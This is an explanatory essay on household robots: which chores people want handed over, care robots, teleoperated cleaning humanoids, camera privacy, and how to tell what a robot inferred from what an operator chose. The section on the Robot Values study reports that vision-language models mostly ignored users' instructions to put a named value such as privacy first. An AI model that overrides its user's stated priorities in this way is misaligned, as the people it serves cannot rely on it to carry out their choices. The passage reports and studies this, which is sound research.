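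People don't necessarily want to hand over the jobs that take longest. *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li et al., 2025) compared the ratings with US government surveys of how people spend their time and how they feel while doing it. Time spent on an activity had almost no correlation with wanting a robot to do it (0.03). People were more likely to want a robot for activities that made them less happy (−0.36) or caused more pain (0.30). Preparing food and drink took more time than any other household activity, but was the one people least wanted a robot to do. They were much keener to hand over cleaning the kitchen afterwards. A helper may therefore be more welcome when it clears the table than when it chooses the glasses, although the survey didn't cover that directly.

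Partners may also want different things. Men gave laundry and sewing a higher priority than women did, while women gave repairs and lawn care a higher priority. Stress predicted which jobs women wanted a robot to do, but it didn't predict men's choices. The link with happiness is the most convincing of these results. Ray and colleagues tested 42 correlations of this kind, so about two would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. Six passed, and three of those involved happiness. The ratings and the feelings came from different people, so the study can't show that any one person wants to hand over the jobs that make them unhappy.

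*Robot Companions* (2011) cites an earlier survey in which people most often refused a robot's help with babysitting, reading aloud, minding a pet, "acting as a butler" and cooking. They most wanted help with polishing windows, cleaning and moving heavy things. Laying the table unasked is rather like acting as a butler, so people may not want that help either.

Priorities can be different for people who can't do these things alone, and fewer than 6% of the people in Li and colleagues' survey reported a disability. In interviews for *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), people with physical disabilities most often wanted to use a robotic arm for eating and drinking. Relatives and medical professionals suggested a wider range of jobs, including making the bed, laundry and help with doctors' appointments, but they were answering a broader question and hadn't yet heard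 about the arm, so the two lists aren't directly comparable. Still, a robot that helps with drinking lets someone who can't lift a glass regain an activity that other people wouldn't think of delegating.

People may also want a robot to do a job but not to decide how. In Yang and colleagues' survey on the sense of agency, most of the 21 young adults preferred a robot that worked by itself for watering plants and fetching the mail. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a human was. They were responding to written descriptions, and people might feel differently after a month with a real robot.

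### Dilemmas about values

Some household decisions involve privacy as well as taste. Suppose a dinner guest isn't drinking alcohol. If the helper asks aloud whether they want a wine glass, it will get a quick answer, but the guest may feel they have to explain themselves. Quietly setting out a wine glass and a water glass would better protect the guest's privacy.

In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) created 8,707 household dilemmas to test how AI models resolve them. In one, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before someone slips, or try to comfort her. In another, the robot is clearing out a storage area when the owner stops to look through a box of mementos.

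They built the dilemmas in stages:

1. They took details such as country, age and household size from a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They added a room and a time of day, and a language model wrote a scene to match.
2. Language models proposed 17 things the robot could do, each serving a different value, such as dignity, privacy or efficiency.
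3. The models wrote how each person in the scene might react to each action, and used these reactions to label the value that the action put first.
4. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view.
5. Another model filtered the results at each stage, and one of the researchers checked the remaining pictures by hand. About 54% of the original 16,000 scenes survived.

Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, most of them small, that robotics researchers use. When free to choose, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing). They were less likely to choose actions that protected privacy or sensitive information.

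The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it didn't. Choosing at random would have succeeded about 20% of the time. Even when a model could correctly identify the value an action served, it rarely followed the instruction. Someone who tells such a helper to put privacy first can't count on it to do so.

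Training one of the models on these dilemmas raised its success in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, so training can reduce the problem, at least for similar dilemmas. Larger models may also follow such instructions better. The study compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would choose privacy more often, and the reactions in its scenes are invented. The results are therefore better evidence that these models ignore instructions than that their own choices are wrong.

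### A robot that asks first

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a robot in the New Hampshire home of Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him, and they have struggled to find enough home care. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot, a wheeled Stretch 4 that the couple call Robbie.

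Robbie rolls into the living room several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, and if he says yes, it shows him a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medication.

The robot chooses when to suggest exercise, and Brian decides whether to do it. This is much easier than setting a table for someone whose goal is unknown, because the behavior to encourage is already specified. The robot only has to pick a reasonable moment and accept Brian's answer. Accepting the answer is harder when the person has dementia. If Brian refuses a glass of water, he may not be thirsty, or he may have forgotten that he hasn't drunk anything all day. Respecting his choice and looking after his health could then require different responses.

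Reminders also leave much of the work undone, such as making lunch. Momotaz Begum, who leads the project, wants to reduce the burden on caregivers, who do far more than provide company. People in her focus groups compared the robot to a coat hanger, and many would have preferred something like a pet, but she says the team learned over time that appearance doesn't matter.

### A cleaner with a person at the controls

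Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, sends humanoid robots to clean people's homes. The company announced the service in July 2026 as a pilot for up to 1,000 households, at $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash. Human operators control them remotely for much of the work.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises one reporter's experience. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. By November the company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings and charged $60 for a weekly visit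 by two robots, or $100 for a single visit.

The dripping taps are probably weak evidence of whether a robot can work out what a household wants, because the human operator knows that people want their taps turned off. The operator more likely couldn't see the drip or couldn't turn the tap far enough with the robot's claw. Similarly, if the robot puts a wine glass back in the right cupboard, the operator may deserve the credit. Tau says the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, but those jobs require little knowledge of anyone's tastes.

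A human operator has good judgment but is also a stranger to the household. In Yang and colleagues' survey, a third party's involvement lowered people's sense of agency more than twice as much as the robot's autonomy did, although trust in the operator made up for over half of that loss. One participant wouldn't trust an outsider to water the plants unless "they too happened to be a plant person". A regular operator who knows the household might therefore be more welcome than a different one each week.

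### Robots for sale

Other companies rely on remote operators too. The best-known example is Neo, a humanoid made by 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries due at the end of 2026. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that Neo was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it. According to Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries*, though, Neo's own AI handles some tasks and an employee takes over the tricky ones.

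It can be hard for an onlooker to tell what a robot does on its own and what a person controls. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes a visit in which Neo walked through the dining room and kitchen on its own while a technician spoke for it and guided its hands. If Neo were setting a dinner table this way, it would walk to the cupboard on its own, but the technician would choose the glass.

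Short visits are also a poor test of whether a helper can learn someone's tastes. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* describes an early Neo that spent two days with a filmmaker in September 2024. Under remote control, it made him coffee and helped with the cooking. In two days a helper can learn how someone takes their coffee, but not whether they use different glasses when friends visit at the weekend.

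### The price of being watched

A helper that learns by watching needs to see into the home. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter describes a visit from Tau's robots, which streamed video to operators a few miles away. Tau can't clean without video, and it keeps the unblurred footage indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it.

The reporter kept the robots out of her bedroom and bathroom and didn't let them handle her laundry. Before they arrived, she put away her mail and taped paper over photographs of herself. Afterwards she wondered whether she had been unnecessarily paranoid. Her preparations took effort that a measure such as speedup would leave out if timing started when the robots came in. Her caution may not be typical. Tau told her that many people would never allow a camera in the house, while many others have no privacy concerns.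 People in the first group are unlikely to book a visit, so reports from satisfied customers don't show how that group would feel about one.

Much of this footage isn't needed to help the household that provides it. To estimate whether someone will want a wine glass tomorrow, the simple rule in the previous section needs only two numbers: how many dinners the helper has seen and how many involved wine glasses. The helper could delete the video every evening and make the same prediction. Tau keeps the footage to train future robots and sets its prices with that in mind, so customers give up some privacy as well as money. Even the two numbers can be sensitive. A record of wine glasses at 26 of the last 30 dinners reveals something about how much a person drinks, and may reveal something about their guests, who never agreed to the arrangement.

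The calculation of expected benefit should include the discomfort of being watched. In the earlier example, watching the person open a cupboard before fetching a glass was worth 4 steps, minus the delay. If the person minds being watched as much as taking 3 extra steps, this falls to 1 step, minus the delay. The helper would then do better to bring one glass of each kind, which is worth 2 steps, or to ask, which interrupts the person but doesn't require a camera.

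### Did the helper infer it, or did someone tell it?

Reports from real homes can show which help people accept, refuse or correct. They rarely show how the helper knew what to do. Imagine a robot that lays wine glasses on 20 evenings:

| Who chose the wine glasses | Evenings | Evenings on which the person kept them |
|---|---|---|
| The person asked for them | 12 | 12 |
| A remote operator chose them | 6 | 6 |
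| The robot's own model chose them | 2 | 0 |

On 18 of 20 evenings, the person kept the glasses. The model was wrong both times it had to decide for itself, though two evenings are too few to judge how well it infers a preference. A customer review might report that the robot gets it right 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure this ability.

A company could separate these cases by recording every request and every operator takeover. With the household's agreement, it could then let the robot choose alone on a few dozen evenings and count how often people swap the glasses. It would still need to compare that count with the count for a robot that always brings the household's usual glasses. To show that it can infer what a person wants on a given evening, the robot would have to bring the other kind when the person wants them, before anyone asks.
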